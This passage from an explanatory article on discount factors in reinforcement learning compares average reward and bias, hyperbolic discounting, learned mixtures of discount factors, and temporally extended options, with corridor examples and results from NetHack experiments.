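Dewanto and Gallagher also relate the two measures for every γ below 1. The gain equals 1−γ times the average of a policy's discounted values, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it in the long run. This is because each reward enters the average with weight 1 from the state where it arrives, weight γ from one step earlier, weight γ² from two steps earlier, and so on.

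At γ = 0.9, this long-run average is 1.67 for repeated trips to the near goal and 1.96 for the far one. By this measure, the far goal is better, even though an agent choosing from its starting cell at the same γ goes left. So γ affects the choice because the agent compares actions from its present state, not because the discounted values rank the two policies differently over a long run.

The gain can't rank two rewards that the agent can collect only once. In the original corridor, the near goal gives a total of 1 and the far goal a total of 10, but both averages go to zero as the number of steps grows. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the same happens in every episodic task if the end of the episode is treated as a state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. Every policy that ends the episode then has a gain of zero, even one that collects no reward.

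The remedy is to use a second measure, the bias, to choose between policies with the same gain. It comes from writing a policy's discounted value for γ close to 1 as

V = g/(1−γ) + h + terms that shrink to zero as γ approaches 1

Here h is the bias, which captures what the policy earns on the way to its long-run average. For the two goals in the corridor, the expansions are

γ^5 = 1 − 5(1−γ) + …

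10γ^50 = 10 − 500(1−γ) + …

Neither goal's discounted value has a term in 1/(1−γ), so both gains are zero. The bias is 1 for the near goal and 10 for the far goal. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain, so it goes to the far goal.

In an episodic task, the bias is the total undiscounted reward, so using average reward with this repair amounts to setting γ = 1. It has the same drawback that two routes to the same goal tie even if one takes ten times as long, because the delays of 5 and 50 appear only in the terms after the bias. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example with two policies that each collect a total of 2, where only the next term in the expansion shows which is better. In 1969, Veinott turned these terms into a series of increasingly strict tests. In a finite task, a finite number of them leaves only the policies that remain optimal for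 every γ close enough to 1.

Optimizing with a discount factor just above the Blackwell threshold applies all these tests at once. Dewanto and Gallagher warn against setting it much closer to 1, because the later terms become too small for the computer to distinguish. For a learning agent, estimation errors become a problem long before rounding does, because the action gap shrinks as γ approaches 1.

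Average reward also has drawbacks in endless tasks. It ignores anything that happens only a limited number of times. An agent that could receive a reward of 1 per step forever would instead walk a million steps without reward to reach a place that gives 1.001 per step, because the walk has no effect on the long-run average. (Bias doesn't help, because it is compared only when the gains are equal.) Using these methods also requires knowing or assuming whether the agent can end up permanently in different parts of the environment. If it can, a single average isn't enough, because the gain depends on where the agent starts. Discounted methods work the same way in both cases.

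### Hyperbolic discounting

A third approach keeps a weight that falls with delay but changes its shape. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay d has the weight

1/(1 + kd)

where k sets how quickly the weight falls. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly, whereas a constant γ removes the same share of the weight on every step.

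In the long corridor, hyperbolic discounting makes the agent go right from its starting cell whatever the value of k. The far goal is worth more when

10/(1 + 50k) > 1/(1 + 5k)

Multiplying out gives 10 + 50k > 1 + 50k, which is always true. The result depends on the layout, because the far reward is ten times as large and ten times as far away. With k = 1, the values are 10/51 and 1/6, the same as the average rewards for repeated trips.

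The longest delay the agent will accept also grows linearly with the size of the larger reward, rather than logarithmically as it does under a constant γ. If the smaller reward is available immediately and k = 1, the agent will wait up to 9 steps for a reward ten times as large and up to 999 steps for one a thousand times as large.

But the agent may not carry out its plans. With k = 1, a reward of 1 now is worth 1 and a reward of 2 at delay 3 is worth 2/4 = 0.5, so the agent takes the smaller one. If both rewards are moved ten steps later, they are worth 1/11 = 0.091 and 2/14 = 0.143, so the agent prefers the larger one. As it waits, the two values become equal when the smaller reward is two steps away, and after that it prefers the smaller one.

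An agent with hyperbolic discounting can likewise set out for a distant goal but switch to a nearer one as it gets close. Suppose a side door in a corridor leads to a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while a reward of 10 lies 45 steps beyond the door. Twenty steps before the door, the agent values the two rewards at 0.048 and 0.152, so it plans to walk past. Three steps before the door, the values are 0.250 and 0.204, so it takes the small reward. An agent with a constant γ of 0.96 would walk past the door as planned.

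Hyperbolic discounting brings back the problem of infinite returns in endless tasks, because the sum of its weights, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. Dewanto and Gallagher leave hyperbolic weights out of their analysis because these weights lack useful properties of a constant γ, such as the expansion into gain, bias and later terms.

### Mixing several discount factors

The Bellman equation relies on a constant factor, so an agent can't use it directly with hyperbolic weights. It can, however, learn several ordinary value functions with different discount factors and combine them. The average of γ^d over all factors between 0 and 1, equally weighted, is

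∫₀¹ γ^d dγ = 1/(1 + d)

which is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1. Other values of k require giving each factor the weight (1/k)·γ^(1/k − 1). With k below 1, this favours factors close to 1. As Samiei and colleagues note, Fedus and colleagues used a mixture of this kind, with fixed weights, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. A program can only learn a limited number of value functions, so it approximates the integral with a sum.

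A mixture of two discount factors is enough to show why preferences reverse. With equal weights on γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now is worth 1 and a reward of 2 at delay 3 is worth 0.027 + 0.729 = 0.756, so the agent prefers the smaller reward. Ten steps earlier, the γ = 0.3 term adds almost nothing to either value. The γ = 0.9 term makes the larger reward worth 0.254 and the smaller one 0.174, so the agent prefers the larger reward.

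Reading γ as a survival probability gives another explanation for these reversals. If the agent doesn't know the risk of stopping at each step and considers every survival probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, its weights are hyperbolic with k = 1. Surviving ten steps is evidence that the risk is low. An agent that takes this into account gives a reward at delay d the weight 11/(11 + d), so a reward of 2 at delay 3 is worth 1.57. This is still more than a reward of 1 now, so the agent keeps its plan. Its horizon grows with age, as with age-dependent discounts. The reversal happens only if the agent ignores what it has learned from surviving.

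In a mixture of discounts, a small weight on undiscounted reward can decide which of two goals the agent chooses. In the long corridor, a weight of about 6% is enough to make the agent go right when the rest is on γ = 0.9. The designer still has to choose the weights, which is harder than choosing a single γ.

Samiei and colleagues let the agent learn the shares. Its value functions are tables that each use a different discount factor and estimate the return of the policy the agent follows. A small network takes the current state as input and outputs each table's share of the combined value. The agent usually takes the action with the highest combined value, and sometimes explores at random. Training adjusts the network so that the combined values come closer to satisfying the Bellman equation with γ = 1.

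If every table were exact and no reward were negative, this training would push the weight towards the highest discount factor, because the combined value would be below the undiscounted return and the tables with higher factors would have larger values. But in the foraging task, where every reward is positive, most of the weight went to factors between 0.5 and 0.97. The method seems to respond to errors in the long-horizon tables as well as to the task's timing. This can be useful, since those tables also led to poor results when used on their own.

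The agent spent 4,000 episodes on each of three tasks in turn: foraging, reaching a single goal, and the Four Rooms task with the vanishing jackpot. It had no fixed discount factor to retune, but Samiei and colleagues helped it adapt by restarting exploration at each change of task and choosing a separate learning rate for each task.

The final returns were between 36 and 40 in all ten runs, close to the best individual discount factors. In Four Rooms, the agent collected the jackpot of 36 in every run, including some where an ordinary agent with the discount factor it favoured would have failed. It collected the eight small rewards, worth 4 in total, less reliably. Samiei and colleagues suggest that too little time remained after the jackpot. They also report that five runs gave more weight to poor discount factors, while four favoured good ones. (These add up to nine of the ten runs.)

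These results show that a learned mixture can work without a hand-picked γ, at least in small tabular tasks. They are weaker evidence that it removes a preference for near rewards, because even a moderate discount factor makes an agent prefer the jackpot. The experiment also didn't compare the mixture with other methods that adjust γ during training.

### Longer steps

An agent can also look further ahead by making fewer decisions. An option is a behaviour that runs for several steps, with a rule for when it stops. A controller chooses an option, runs it until it stops, and then chooses another. For example, walking to the far end of the corridor could be a single fifty-step option.

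Whether this changes the agent's preferences depends on how the designer applies γ. If γ still applies to each individual step, an option that lasts l steps multiplies all later rewards by γ^l. The far goal's 45 extra steps then multiply its value by γ^45, as before, and the switching discount stays at 0.950. Options may still make learning easier, because information about a distant reward reaches earlier states in fewer updates.

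If γ applies once per decision, the preference for the near goal can disappear. With one option for walking to each end, both goals are one decision away and have equal weights, so the agent goes to the larger reward at any γ above 0. With options that each cover five cells, the near goal is one decision away and the far goal is ten, so the switching discount is (1/10)^(1/9), or about 0.774 per decision.

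The drawback is that time within an option is not discounted, so an option that wastes 1,000 steps before reaching a goal is worth as much as one that goes straight there. The agent's preferences also depend on how the designer divides the task, because splitting an option in two makes the same journey more heavily discounted. Poorly chosen options can also limit how well the agent does. Matthews and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem by Fruit and Lazaric that splits the agent's total shortfall into two parts. One comes from learning which options to use. The other comes from the gap between the best policy the options allow and the best policy overall, and it adds up on every step however well the controller learns.

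To make that gap smaller, Matthews and colleagues gave their NetHack agent a continuous range of behaviours instead of a short list. Five reward functions encourage it to explore the map, go back up a level, improve its armour, eat and gain experience. A controller sets how much each one counts and for how long, from 1 to 128 steps. A second policy, which shares most of the network, then chooses the individual actions. (In practice, the controller picks each weight from a few fixed levels, because this worked better.)

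Over 40 billion steps of training, this agent learned more slowly than the others at first, but overtook them after about 5 billion steps and reached a higher final score. It was also the only one that regularly explored both main branches of the early dungeon. It found the entrance to a third area, Sokoban, about twice as often as the next best agent. Reaching Sokoban requires going up a staircase, so an agent that only descends will miss it.

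Varying the controller's discount factor gave little support for the idea that this result comes from better long-range planning. The factor was applied per individual step, so it was directly comparable with an ordinary agent's. In runs of 8 billion steps, changing it had only a limited effect on the score, and the best results came when it was about the same as the second policy's factor of 0.999. Even with a controller factor near 0.99, the agent beat an ordinary PPO agent at 0.9995, the best setting in the earlier sweep.

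Matthews and colleagues think the advantage comes from better exploration. When they added more reward functions, their agent generally improved, while an earlier method that could use only one at a time got worse. The controller can try many combinations and change them during the game, which would take a designer far too long to do by hand.

The experiment doesn't rule out a role for long horizons, because a controller with a short horizon could still rely on a policy trained with a much longer one. The second policy kept a discount factor of 0.999, an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, in every run of the sweep. It also learned each behaviour as though that behaviour would continue until the end of the episode, even though the controller could change it after at most 128 steps.
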